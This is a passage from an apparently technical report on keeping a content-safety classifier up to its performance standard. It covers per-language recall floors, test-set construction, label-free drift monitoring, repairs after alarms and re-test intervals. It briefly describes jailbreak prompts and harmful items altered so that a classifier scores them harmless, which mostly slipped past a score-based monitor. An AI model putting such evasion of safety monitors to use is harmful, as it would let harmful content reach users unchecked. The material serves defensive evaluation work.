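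Each entry then needs a floor. The overall floor of 0.85 came from the 1,500 misses a day that the service can tolerate, but this reasoning doesn't work for small languages, because all 500 harmful items in them could get through without exceeding the limit. Someone who reads only Tamil doesn't benefit from good results in English, so the fairest starting point is a floor of 0.85 for every language. If a language can't reach it yet, the owner can set a lower floor with an end date and compensating measures.

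Each language also needs its own limit on false positives, because the Arabic users in BSR's review suffered mainly from wrongful removals. Measuring false positives by language takes little extra testing. Reviewers already check every flag, so the team only has to split the reviewers' decisions by language. This works only if the reviewers understand the posts.

The annex to the example standard might then include these rows:

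| Language and written form | Recall floor | Caught in the last re-test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.85 | 231 of 250 | Meets the standard |
| Bangla script | 0.85 | 225 of 250 | Meets the standard |
| Tamil | 0.85 | 216 of 250 | Unproven: the lower bound is about 0.83 |
| Romanised Bangla | 0.85 | 140 of 250 | Breach |
| Any language not listed | None | Not tested | Classifier not counted as a barrier |

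### Collecting and labelling the test items

The example service supports 24 languages. Detecting a fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.85 requires 250 harmful items per language, so the service needs 6,000 items, plus 250 for each additional written form.

Finding 6,000 harmful posts by random sampling would take about 6 million labels, which would occupy the service's whole review team for more than 100 days. HateDay had three people label each of its 240,000 tweets, but each sample contained only 31 to 430 hateful ones. A language with 0.1% of the traffic has only ten harmful posts a day, so collecting 250 would take 25 days even if the team found every one.

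Most of the items will have to come from user reports, the backup classifier and native-speaking writers. If it takes ten minutes to find or write an item and label it, the 6,000 items will take 1,000 hours of work. Replacing a fifth of them would take another 200 hours at each quarterly re-test.

Translating an English test set is much cheaper than building a native one, and developers often do it. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a multilingual test set made by machine translation because good native ones are scarce. But translation errors can distort the results. Zhang and colleagues found that overall translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how hard a prompt was in a given language, yet severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme results. Translated sets also miss local subjects, and *SEA-Guard* (2026) adds that machine translation is poor for many Southeast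 Asian languages.

Native items can be harder or easier than translated ones. General language models did worst on the one Bangla source that people wrote from Bangladeshi court records and news reports, assigning the right severity to 9% of its prompts, compared with 18% to 52% for the other safety datasets. That source contained unusually many severe items, which the models tended to underrate in every dataset. In the Southeast Asian study, several models scored higher on prompts by native speakers than on translated ones. Since nobody can predict the direction of the difference, a service should use native items for the result it relies on.

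Translated items still make a good first screen. *MrGuard* (2025) measures consistency as the share of items that get the same verdict in English and in another language. If a classifier catches an English item but passes its translation, either the classifier or the translation is wrong, and a native speaker can soon tell which. A high consistency score is less informative, because the classifier may be wrong in both languages.

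Labellers should be native speakers who know the dialect and the local context. Tasawong and colleagues found that labellers disagreed more on cultural topics than on general ones. For example, some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others did not. Using a single labeller would have hidden that disagreement, so each item needs at least three, and the policy team should settle the cases where they disagree. HateDay's labellers also practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached a set level, which seems a sensible precaution for any new language team.

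Testing many languages also produces more false alarms. When a classifier's recall is 0.90, the 250-item test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. If recall is 0.90 in all 24 languages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. An alarm in a single language should therefore lead first to a second sample of a size fixed in advance. Compensating measures should start immediately only when recall is far below the floor, as for romanised Bangla in the annex.

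### Translating posts into English

A service can translate posts into English and run its English classifier on them, instead of finding a good classifier for each language. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta, compared the two approaches on toxic posts written and labelled by people. Translation beat classifiers trained on other kinds of data in 13 of 16 languages, but it beat classifiers trained on matching data in the same language in only 3 of 7.

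These counts compare the best combination of translator and classifier with the best direct classifier for each language. A service can't identify the best combination without native test items, so it still needs to collect them if it uses translation. Translation also helped less in languages with lower translation quality and less available text, which are the languages that most need help.

Translation also adds new ways to fail. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translators can hide toxic content or introduce it, and that dialect and mixed-language text are especially prone to errors. Language models trained to be safe sometimes refuse to translate harmful text. The English classifier then receives the refusal instead of the post and will probably score it as harmless. The service should send every refusal to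 a reviewer. Using a single translator for 23 languages would also create a risk of common-cause failure, since one bad update could lower recall in all of them.

Adding machine-translated training data does not reliably improve a classifier's performance in the target language. In *LionGuard 2*, a version trained only on Singlish scored an F1 of 51 on one Tamil test, but it scored 23 after the developers added machine-translated Malay and Tamil data.

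For the example service, a direct classifier is probably better in languages with enough native training data, and translation is probably better in the others until such data exist. Where the volume is manageable, the service could also use translation to recheck posts that the direct classifier passes.

### Pooling related languages

Testing 24 languages separately is expensive, and a classifier may perform similarly on related languages. Developers already rely on this similarity when they train models. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages into clusters and trains a classifier on 13 of the languages. Pooling languages is riskier in a test, because a group average can hide one weak language just as the overall average does. In the Southeast Asian study, a regional average would have hidden the fact that Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores throughout. Even two written forms of Bangla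 were too different to pool.

A compromise is to test each of the nine largest languages with 250 items and each of the other fifteen with 50. The total is 3,000 items, half as many as in the full plan. With 50 items, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.90 to about 0.78 in a single language. If the fifteen languages form three groups of five, each group has 250 items, enough to detect a fall to 0.85 that affects the whole group.

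This plan would easily detect a recall of 0.50, but it could miss a fall to 0.82 in one small language for years. That seems acceptable for languages with little traffic, as long as a language moves up to 250 test items when its traffic grows or violence breaks out where people speak it.

### Languages nobody has tested

A classifier will return a score for text in any language, even one absent from its training data. The example standard should therefore count posts in unlisted languages as unscored. The standard's availability requirement is that the classifier score 99.9% of items, so the service breaches it once unlisted languages exceed 0.1% of traffic, or 10,000 posts a day. The owner then has three months to build a test set for the unlisted language with the most posts.

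Until then, the service translates these posts and runs the English classifier on the result, but does not count this as a tested barrier. Any post the classifier passes goes to a reviewer at 1,000 views instead of the usual 10,000. The reviewer should read the language or have help from someone who does, because a reviewer who sees only the translation will repeat its mistakes. If the service can't find anyone who reads the language, it should stop recommending those posts and should not launch or advertise where the language is spoken.

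## Watching for drift between tests without labels

Between quarterly re-tests, the example service has almost no labels for the items that pass. The team can still watch the items and their scores for signs that recall has fallen, but whether such signs appear depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an item and y its true label, harmful or harmless. The traffic follows a joint distribution P(x, y), which factors in two ways:

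P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

Here P(y|x) is the chance that a given item counts as harmful, and P(x|y) describes what harmful items, or harmless ones, look like. Distribution shift then divides into three kinds:

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. A football tournament brings many more posts about football, but each post is as harmful or harmless as it would have been before.
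- In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. A spammer sends twice as many copies of the same messages, so the harmful share rises but harmful items look the same as before.
- In concept shift, P(y|x) changes. The policy team tightens a rule, or a harmless emoji becomes a code for a drug, so the same post now has a different label.

The three kinds of shift overlap, since extra spam also changes the mix of inputs, but they affect the classifier differently. Recall depends only on what harmful items look like, so pure label shift increases the number of misses but leaves recall and the false-positive rate unchanged. Covariate shift can lower recall if the classifier handles the new kinds of posts badly. Concept shift can lower recall even when what people post stays the same.

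### Why concept shift can be invisible

The scores, flags and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the content of a text) come from x alone. If P(x) stays the same, their distributions stay the same, even if the labels change.

Suppose the policy team widens the harassment rule, and 1,000 posts a day that used to be harmless now break it. The classifier lets all of them through, as it did last week. It still catches 9,000 harmful items a day, but there are now 11,000 instead of 10,000, so recall has fallen from 0.90 to 0.82, which is below the floor. The service still gets 58,950 flags a day, the scores have the same distribution, and the backup classifier disagrees with the main one exactly as often as before.

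*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a general version of this argument. It constructs two distributions with identical inputs but different labels, so any method that uses no labels must behave the same way on both. More unlabelled data improves the estimate of P(x) but doesn't help determine which distribution is the true one. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate accuracy on new unlabelled data without assumptions about the shift, and that no single method works for every kind of shift.

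Neither result rules out label-free monitoring altogether. For instance, if the team knows that only the harmful share has changed, it can learn a lot from the flags. Pure concept shift may also be rare, because people who adopt a new code word usually start using it more often, which changes P(x) a little. The policy change in the example would lead to a re-test under the standard anyway.

### Comparing inputs and scores with a reference

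The most direct method is a two-sample test. The team saves a reference sample from a period when the classifier met its standard, then checks whether recent items could plausibly come from the same distribution. For text, the test usually compares embeddings. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the recent sample + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two

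With a suitable measure of similarity, the true value of the statistic is zero only if the two distributions are identical. To set an alarm level, the team repeatedly splits the reference sample at random and records how large the statistic gets by chance.

This method assumes that a fall in recall comes with a change in the inputs, and that harmless changes are small by comparison. The second assumption is the weaker one on a public platform, because a football final changes the embeddings at least as much as a wave of abuse.

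The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is simpler because it uses only the classifier's scores. For every score s, it compares the share of recent items scoring at most s with the same share in the reference sample. The test statistic D is the largest gap between these shares across all scores. Using the test to detect a loss of recall assumes that the loss changes the distribution of scores.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a KS monitor on four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, Singlish, or jailbreaks (prompts written to get a chatbot to ignore its rules). There were 800 runs, covering five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window sizes for each classifier.

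In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the monitor gave its first alarm after the change and gave none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 items, the alarm came an average of about 40 items after the change. The monitor eventually gave an alarm in every run, and the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms.

These results are less relevant to recall than they look. As Leong acknowledges, most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were not, so the experiment tested how well the monitors detect a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A perfect classifier would also have set off the alarm, by correctly giving the harmful prompts high scores. In a small additional test, the new prompts were 22 harmful ones altered so that one of the classifiers scored them as harmless. The monitor on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

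Normal variety in the traffic is another problem because it can raise the false-alarm rate. The rate was between 2% and 10% on the original harmless prompts, depending on the classifier. When Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

The share of harmful items matters even more. In the experiment, all the items after the change came from the new source, while only 0.1% of the example service's items are harmful. If its recall falls from 0.90 to 0.80, 1,000 more of its 10 million daily items score below the threshold, and D may change by only 0.0001. With a very large reference sample, D has to exceed roughly 1.36/√n to be significant at the 5% level, so detecting a change of 0.0001 takes about 185 million items, or 18 days of traffic. Over 18 days, changes in the harmless content will almost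 certainly shift D by more than that, so the test will raise an alarm even if recall hasn't fallen.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better at detecting small, persistent changes. It is a running total that grows whenever the scores exceed their usual average by more than a set allowance, and it cannot fall below zero. In Leong's simulation, the KS test detected the change in 80% of streams when 20% of items came from the new source. CUSUM did so at 4%, although the alarm then took about 930 items. However, 4% is 40 times the harmful share at the example service.

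### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

The flag rate is the easiest figure to watch. It combines correct and false flags:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate)/(recall − false-positive rate)

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) developed this into a method for any number of categories. It replaces the two error rates with a confusion matrix, which lists how often the classifier predicts each category for items of each true category. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate as long as the matrix is invertible. With two categories, this means that recall must differ from the false-positive rate.

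The method assumes pure label shift. Lipton and colleagues had medical diagnosis in mind, where an epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. Harmful content fits this assumption less well, because a new campaign often brings new wording as well as more posts. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also covers methods that use the classifier's full scores instead of only its verdicts, but they make the same assumption.

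Suppose the example service's flag rate rises from 0.59% to 0.80%, or from 58,950 to 80,000 flags a day. If recall is still 0.90 and the false-positive rate is still 0.5%, prevalence has risen from 0.10% to (0.0080 − 0.0050)/(0.90 − 0.005), or 0.34%. The same flag rate would also result if prevalence were unchanged and the false-positive rate had risen to 0.71%, or if prevalence had risen to 0.38% and recall had fallen to 0.80.

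| Explanation | Harmful items per day | Caught | Missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence 0.34%, error rates unchanged | 33,500 | 30,200 | 3,350 | 49,800 | 38% |
| False-positive rate 0.71%, prevalence unchanged | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 71,000 | 11% |
| Prevalence 0.38%, recall 0.80 | 37,700 | 30,200 | 7,550 | 49,800 | 38% |

Finding the right explanation requires labels. Reviewers check every flag, so within a day their decisions show whether precision is near 11% or 38%. That confirms or rules out the rise in false positives, but it can't distinguish the first row from the third, because the flagged items look almost the same in both.

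To tell those two apart, the team has to label items the classifier passed. A random sample of 30,000 would contain about 10 misses if recall is 0.90 and about 23 if it is 0.80. Labelling the sample would take roughly half a day of the review team's normal capacity.

The first row is a problem even though recall meets the floor of 0.85, because the service now has more than twice the 1,500 misses a day it decided it could tolerate. Getting back to 1,500 at this prevalence would require a recall of about 0.955. The owner should therefore review the floor whenever a labelled sample confirms a large rise in prevalence.

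### Estimating errors from confidence and disagreement

If a classifier's scores are calibrated, adding up the scores of all the items that passed gives the expected number of misses. This takes almost no work, but the scores must be calibrated on current traffic, and drift can ruin that calibration. If people find a way to post 1,000 harmful items that the classifier scores at 0.01, the estimated number of misses rises by only 10.

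*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* introduced a variant called average thresholded confidence (ATC). On labelled data, the team finds the confidence level at which the share of items below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of new traffic below that level is then the estimated error rate. ATC doesn't require calibrated scores, but it assumes that the classifier becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate, and confident misses violate that assumption.

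Another option is to run a second classifier on the same traffic and watch how often the two disagree. This assumes that they don't make the same mistakes. If both miss a new kind of harm, the number of disagreements stays the same.

Even a useful second classifier gives only a faint signal that the main classifier's recall has fallen. Suppose the example service's backup also flags 0.5% of harmless items, mostly different ones from those the main classifier flags, and catches 60% of the main classifier's misses. On a normal day, it flags about 50,300 items that the main classifier passed, 600 of them harmful. If the main classifier's recall falls to 0.80, the total rises to about 50,900, just over 1% more. These disagreements are more useful for finding misses, because on a normal day 1.2% of them are harmful, compared with 0.01% of all passed items.

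### Training models to predict the classifier's errors

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, train small models, called probes, to estimate the probability that a classifier's verdict is wrong. A probe's input is the classifier's internal state, the several thousand numbers the classifier computes just before giving a verdict. They use one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, because a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing something harmful and an "unsafe" verdict only by blocking something harmless. The correct labels came from a language model applying a written policy, and the model's labels agreed with human labels on 92% to 93% of items.

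Sandoval and Topcu prove that if a probe is calibrated to current traffic, its average estimate over the passed items equals the share of them that are misses. They also warn that drift erodes this calibration, so their monitor counts the verdicts that the probes rate as doubtful instead of relying on the average to measure accuracy. It raises an alarm when the count stays above its usual level.

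They tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm that the probes had not seen in training. Each run began with 2,000 items of ordinary traffic. The share from the new category then rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items. There were ten runs per category, and the researchers also tried two simpler monitors on the same streams:

| Monitor | Runs with an alarm, out of 100 | Median share of new material at first alarm | False alarms in 90 unchanged streams |
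|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on the internal state | 100 | 11.5% | 14 |
| KS test on scores | 100 | 13.4% | 0 |
| ATC, adapted for continuous monitoring | Not reported | Not reported | 90 |

The KS test arguably did better than the probes here, since it alarmed only slightly later and gave no false alarms. ATC alarmed on every unchanged stream because the share of low-confidence items rose from 6.1% in the calibration period to 7.3% afterwards, without any added harm. All three monitors were allowed a false-alarm rate of 30% per stream. With a stricter limit of 5% and thresholds set from replayed traffic, ATC alarmed on only 8 of the 90 streams, so much of its failure came from the choice of threshold.

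A content service would have to detect much smaller changes. Depending on the category, 10% to 41% of the new material was harmful and got past the classifier. At the median first alarm, these misses therefore made up roughly 1% to 5% of all traffic, compared with 0.01% at the example service. The drift was also artificial, with one category added at a time on a fixed schedule.

The probes also need access to the classifier's internals, which a vendor's API usually doesn't provide. A probe that used only Llama Guard 3's score recovered 10% of the missed unsafe items in the same dataset, while one that used the internal state recovered 35%.

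In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) of Microsoft tried to predict classifier errors for services whose privacy rules forbid staff to read users' messages. They gave a separate model the input and the classifier's verdict, and had it predict whether the verdict was correct. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, they trained or prompted this model on 12 safety datasets and tested it on a thirteenth, repeating this until each dataset had served as the test for each of three safety classifiers.

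GPT-5.4 with instructions and ten examples gave the best results. For the weakest classifier, which was right 58% of the time, it correctly identified whether a verdict was right or wrong 84% of the time, about 25 percentage points better than trusting every verdict. The best gains for the two stronger classifiers were 11 and 14 points. For one of them, two of the three prompting methods beat trusting every verdict on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

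These gains depend on the classifiers making many mistakes. The example classifier is right about 99.5% of the time on its own traffic, so a model that predicts its errors would have to be extremely accurate to do better than assuming every verdict is correct.

Faulkner and colleagues also measured calibration for the models that produced probabilities, which did not include GPT-5.4. In the best case, predicted and actual accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points on average. They conclude that the method is useful for ranking verdicts and deciding which to withhold, but not necessarily for estimating overall accuracy. The example service could use the ranking to choose which passed items to label first, but not to measure a miss rate of 0.01%.

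### Repairing the classifier after an alarm

Some systems try to correct their decisions automatically as soon as they detect a shift. Leong tested a repair based on conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of a single label. The set is supposed to contain the true label 90% of the time, and the system can send an item to a person when the set contains both labels or neither. After an alarm, the repair gives more weight to older labelled examples that resemble the new traffic. It finds them by training a simple model to tell old items from new ones.

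The reweighting failed for three of the four classifiers. Their embeddings had so many dimensions that the simple model could separate old from new items perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight and the reweighting had almost no effect. No error message appeared. For Llama Guard 3 on paraphrased prompts, the share of sets containing the true label fell from 0.89 to about 0.18, and reweighting raised it only to 0.19.

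When the new traffic consisted of jailbreaks, reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions improved the share from 0.56 to 0.89 for Llama Guard 3 and from 0.69 to 0.90 for ShieldGemma, a similar model from Google. Leong did not test the reduced embeddings on the other kinds of shift. The calibration items were also all harmless and the later ones all harmful, so the test combined several changes.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the kind of shift matters for a repair. The paper studies systems that act only when confident enough, with a target of being right in at least 90% of the cases they act on. One experiment used CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant that includes some the assistant isn't meant to handle. When such requests rose to 30% of the traffic, the system with its old settings was right only 75.3% of the time. Reweighting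 the old data by the true new proportions raised this to 93.5%, but the system then acted on only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it acted on 68.7% but was right only 86.7% of the time, below the target.

To test concept shift, Priye and colleagues kept the inputs the same and turned a fraction of the confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting could not help because the old and new inputs had the same distribution. When they changed 5% of those answers, fresh labels restored accuracy to 91.3%, and the system acted on about half of requests. When they changed 10%, the system could no longer act on any requests.

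The study's monitor was slow to detect drift even though it labelled 5% of traffic. Within 2,000 probes (the study's term for its checks on traffic), it detected a 2.5% concept shift only 11.3% of the time. If those probes include unlabelled requests, they supplied only about 100 labels, which would explain much of the delay. The test involved sorting requests by purpose rather than moderating content, so the exact figure won't carry over to a safety classifier, but it does show that labelling a small fraction of traffic doesn't guarantee quick detection.

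Sandoval and Topcu use fresh labels for their repair. Each alarm leads to an audit of 300 labelled items, which they use to update the probes. They then check the updated probes on another 300. If the update fails, the audit can grow to 1,200 labels before they retrain the classifier itself. Of 100 simulated episodes, 79 ended with an accepted update, with a median of 600 labels used per episode.

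However, many of the accepted updates changed little. Recall improved in 44 of the 79 cases, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. An update could pass without improving anything, because it only had to keep recall and false positives within five percentage points of their pre-drift levels.

### An alarm procedure

For the example service, an alarm should lead to a labelled sample, and only the labels should lead to a verdict on the classifier. The owner could write the procedure into the performance standard:

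1. Save a reference sample from a period in which a re-test showed that the classifier met its standard. Include weekdays, weekends and every listed language.
2. Choose a few figures to watch each day, such as the flag rate, the score distribution and the number of flags that reviewers confirm as harmful.
3. Decide how many false alarms the team can afford, and set the alarm levels by replaying past traffic.
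4. When an alarm sounds, save the recent items and check for simple causes, such as a broken upload route, a changed threshold or an upstream model update.
5. Use the reviewers' decisions to see whether precision has changed.
6. Label a sample of passed items from the period since the change began. Fix its size in advance and draw part of it entirely at random.
7. Apply the standard's three possible results to the estimated recall, and start the compensating measures if recall is below the floor.
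8. Keep the old reference until labels show that the classifier meets its standard on the new traffic.

The confirmed flags in step 2 are useful because the service already pays for those labels. If recall falls from 0.90 to 0.80 at constant prevalence, the total number of flags barely changes, but confirmed harmful flags fall by 11%, from 9,000 to 8,000 a day. A drop in prevalence could cause the same fall, so the team still needs a sample of passed items to tell which happened.

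As with re-tests by language, more separate checks in step 3 mean more false alarms. If the service watches two figures in each of its 24 languages, it makes 48 checks a day. A false-alarm rate of 1% per check would then produce about 44 false alarms a quarter. If each led to 30,000 labels, together they would take about 22 days of the review team's normal capacity. To get only one false alarm a quarter, the rate per check has to be about 0.02%, which makes the monitor less sensitive. Pooling languages also helps, as long as the team still watches single languages for large changes.

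The replayed traffic should cover ordinary disruptions such as holidays and sporting events, or the monitor will treat them as drift. Leong set each alarm level from just 50 unchanged streams and describes the result as noisy. A service with years of logs can set less noisy levels if it leaves out any period later found to contain a breach.

The first labelled sample may be inconclusive. Suppose that in the earlier example, where flags rose to 80,000 a day, the team labels 30,000 passed items and finds 10 misses. Estimated recall is then 0.90, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 0.84, so the team still can't confirm that recall meets the standard. It then labels a second round of items under the same rules as in a re-test.

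A check that raises no alarm should be logged as "no alarm", never as "pass", because the classifier can breach its standard without triggering one. Suppose recall falls to 0.80 while prevalence rises from 0.100% to 0.113%. The classifier still flags 58,950 items a day and reviewers still confirm about 9,000 of them, but the number of misses has more than doubled, to about 2,250. Every figure based on the flags looks normal, so the breach can be detected only by reviewing a sample of the items the classifier didn't flag.

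Sandoval and Topcu also found that a monitor can become less sensitive over time. In their main test, fraud and material-harm content each set off the alarm in all ten runs. In a later experiment, they added several categories one after another and included each in the reference traffic once an update had passed. Fraud arrived fifth in one sequence and material harm fourth in another, and neither set off an alarm. By that point, added material made up 54% of the reference in the first sequence and 43% in the second. Without an alarm there was no audit, so the researchers had no labels to check whether the new content was getting through.

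## Choosing how often to re-test

The example service needs re-tests even when nothing seems wrong, because a monitor can miss a breach. Its standard initially requires a re-test every three months, and the owner must later decide whether experience justifies a different interval. Process plants have rules for this decision, but those rules rely on having many similar devices.

### How process plants set and revise intervals

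A new plant has no failure records, so its engineers start from generic failure rates. The *PDS Data Handbook* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) gives such rates for oil and gas equipment, based on experience at existing facilities. The engineers then choose a test interval short enough to meet the PFD requirement. Once the plant has run for a few years, they can replace the generic rates with rates from the plant's own records.

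The Norwegian research institute SINTEF publishes the standard guidance on this step. The current edition is by Håbrekke, Hauge and Lundteigen (2023), *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*. A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, control logic and valves or switches that acts when it detects a hazard. The first edition, by Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, sets out the original method:

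1. Pool comparable devices, such as all the smoke detectors on a platform.
2. Count the hidden dangerous failures in the pool.
3. Divide the count by the total hours in service to get an updated failure rate.
4. Calculate a 90% interval for that rate.
5. Compare the rate and its interval with the rate assumed in the design.
6. Look for practical reasons not to change the test interval, then decide.

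The main example is a plant with 800 smoke detectors that have been in service for two years, a combined 14,016,000 hours. At the failure rate assumed in the design, 8.0E-07 per hour, about 11 hidden failures would be expected, but the plant recorded only 2. The updated rate is 2/14,016,000, or 1.4E-07 per hour.

For x failures in t hours, the 90% interval for the failure rate runs from χ²(5%, 2x)/(2t) to χ²(95%, 2x + 2)/(2t), where χ²(q, d) is the q percentile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. With two failures, the percentiles are 0.71 and 12.59, so the interval is 2.5E-08 to 4.5E-07 per hour.

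Two rules then apply:

- If the updated rate is less than half the design rate and the whole interval is below the design rate, the plant can consider doubling the test interval.
- If the updated rate is more than twice the design rate and the whole interval is above it, the plant must halve the test interval.

The smoke detectors meet both conditions for doubling. The plant may choose whether to lengthen an interval after good results, but it must shorten the interval after bad ones. It can't more than double or halve the interval in one change, and no interval may exceed 36 months, the longest time between planned shutdowns on the Norwegian shelf. Hauge and Lundteigen chose such large steps because companies test in batches, often during a shutdown, so an interval of 13 months would be of little use.

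For smaller pools, the method combines the plant's records with the design rate. In another example, 35 blowdown valves, which release gas pressure in an emergency, had one hidden failure in three years, or about 920,000 hours across all the valves. The method treats the design rate of 2.9E-06 per hour as one additional failure in about 350,000 additional hours. The combined rate is (1 + 1)/(350,000 + 920,000), or 1.6E-06 per hour.

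Hauge, Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Updating the failure rates and test intervals in the operational phase*, use the same valves to show how to adjust the test interval. The PFD depends on the failure rate multiplied by the interval, so the interval can grow in proportion as the rate falls. The original 12 months becomes 12 × 2.9/1.6, or about 22 months, which the method rounds down to the nearest permitted interval, 18 months. *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* (2020) adds the option of comparing the measured PFD directly with the PFD requirement.

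The practical checks in step 6 can override the calculated test interval. For example, a low failure count may only mean that the tests miss some failures. If several devices fail for the same reason, Hauge and Lundteigen recommend finding and removing the cause instead of testing more often.

### Applying the rules to a classifier

The same reasoning can set a classifier's first re-test interval. The example classifier has 0.4 breaches a year. The 60% that the re-test can reveal keep it below standard for about 11 days a year with quarterly re-tests, or 22 days with half-yearly ones. The owner can choose between these intervals in the same way as for the recall floor, by deciding how much harm the service can tolerate.

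Revising the interval is much harder because there is only one classifier. If it has no breaches in t years, the upper 90% limit on its breach rate is 2.3/t, which falls below the assumed 0.4 only after 5.8 years. The rule for halving the interval would require three breaches within two years, but most owners would reasonably act after the first.

The service may never accumulate even those 5.8 years of experience. Hauge and Lundteigen count only experience with the equipment currently installed, so a vendor that replaces its model every year would reset the count each time. The service also can't count its 24 languages as 24 devices, because a bad update or a wrong threshold can affect all of them at once. Other companies that use the same model could share their results, but their traffic and policies are different.

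In *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data* (2006), Vatn multiplies old data by 0.9 at each update to give it less weight, which suits classifiers. He also gives less weight to failures whose causes engineers have dealt with. This is reasonable for a valve with a limited number of failure causes, but less so for a classifier. Teaching a classifier last month's code word removes one cause of misses, but the people who used that word will probably invent a new one.

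A run of good results can also be misleading. *Safety and Inspection Planning of Older Installations* (Sørensen and Ersdal) describes this problem for cracks in offshore platforms. When inspections find no cracks, the usual statistical updating keeps lengthening the intervals between inspections, although an ageing platform needs shorter ones. The same problem arises for a classifier as its training data ages, because past passes are weak evidence of how it will perform on next year's traffic.

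Attackers also undermine the PFD formula's assumption that failures stay hidden for half an interval on average. If people find a way past the classifier just after a re-test, the breach can last the full three months. If every breach the re-test can reveal started then, the time below standard would double from 11 days a year to 22. The owner should keep the test dates confidential and vary them by a few weeks.

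### Methods for instruments that drift

Measuring instruments may be a better comparison than valves, because many of them lose accuracy gradually. Two international bodies, ILAC for laboratory accreditation and OIML for legal metrology, publish joint advice on how often to calibrate them. The methods below are from their 2007 *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments*, which they replaced in 2022 with *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment*.

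The 2007 guidelines advise against setting an interval by intuition and never reviewing it. The simplest alternative is the staircase method. The next interval gets longer if calibration shows that an instrument's error is within, for example, 80% of the permitted maximum, and shorter if the error is above the maximum.

For the example classifier, recall may fall by at most five points, from 0.90 to 0.85, so the rule would lengthen the interval whenever measured recall was at least 0.86. The rule works for instruments because a laboratory can measure their error precisely. But in a re-test with 250 harmful items, a classifier whose true recall is exactly 0.85 would score 0.86 or higher about one time in three. A safer rule is to lengthen the interval only when the lower confidence bound on recall is above the 0.85 floor in several re-tests in a row.

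In the control-chart method, the laboratory plots successive results and calculates the drift from them. This needs a lot of data when the results are noisy. ILAC and OIML also describe "black-box" testing, in which a simple device (the black box) checks a few critical readings every day, and a bad reading sends the instrument for a full calibration. Drift monitoring and daily seeded items do the same for a classifier. ILAC and OIML warn that the instrument may fail on something the box doesn't measure and that the box may change too. Both warnings apply to drift monitors.

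### How quickly re-tests detect gradual drift

Suppose the example classifier starts with a recall of 0.90 and loses half a percentage point a month, reaching the floor of 0.85 at month ten. Each re-test uses 250 fresh harmful items and raises an alarm when measured recall is below about 0.869, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%. An alarm leads to a test on a larger sample while there is still time to retrain.

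The chance of an alarm at each quarterly re-test before the breach is:

| Month | True recall | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.885 | 21% |
| 6 | 0.870 | 48% |
| 9 | 0.855 | 73% |

The chance that all three re-tests miss the decline is 0.79 × 0.52 × 0.27, or about 11%, so quarterly testing gives an 89% chance of an alarm before the breach. Half-yearly testing gives a 48% chance, because only the month-six re-test falls before month ten.

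With the same total number of items, larger re-tests don't fully make up for testing less often. A half-yearly re-test with 500 items would raise the alarm below about 0.878 and detect the decline at month six about 70% of the time. Monthly re-tests with 250 items would detect the decline before the breach more than 99% of the time, but they would need three times as many items as quarterly re-tests and raise at least one false alarm in 46% of years without drift, compared with 19% for quarterly re-tests.

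These results assume that the decline starts just after a re-test. If it starts at some other point in the interval, the chance of an early alarm ranges from about 72% to 94% for quarterly re-tests and from 29% to 86% for half-yearly ones. The team can't control when the decline starts, which is another reason to prefer the shorter interval.

The right interval depends just as much on how fast the classifier declines. At one point a month, it would reach the floor at month five. Only one quarterly re-test would fall before then, with a 48% chance of detecting the decline. At a quarter of a point a month, half-yearly re-tests would have an 89% chance of detecting it. A useful rule is therefore to schedule at least three re-tests before the classifier is expected to reach its floor.

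The team can use its own test results to estimate how fast the classifier is declining, but a precise estimate takes time. With the launch test and three quarterly re-tests, an estimated decline of 0.5 points a month has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 1.1. After two years of quarterly re-tests, the interval narrows to about 0.2 points either side of the estimate, provided the vendor hasn't replaced the model.

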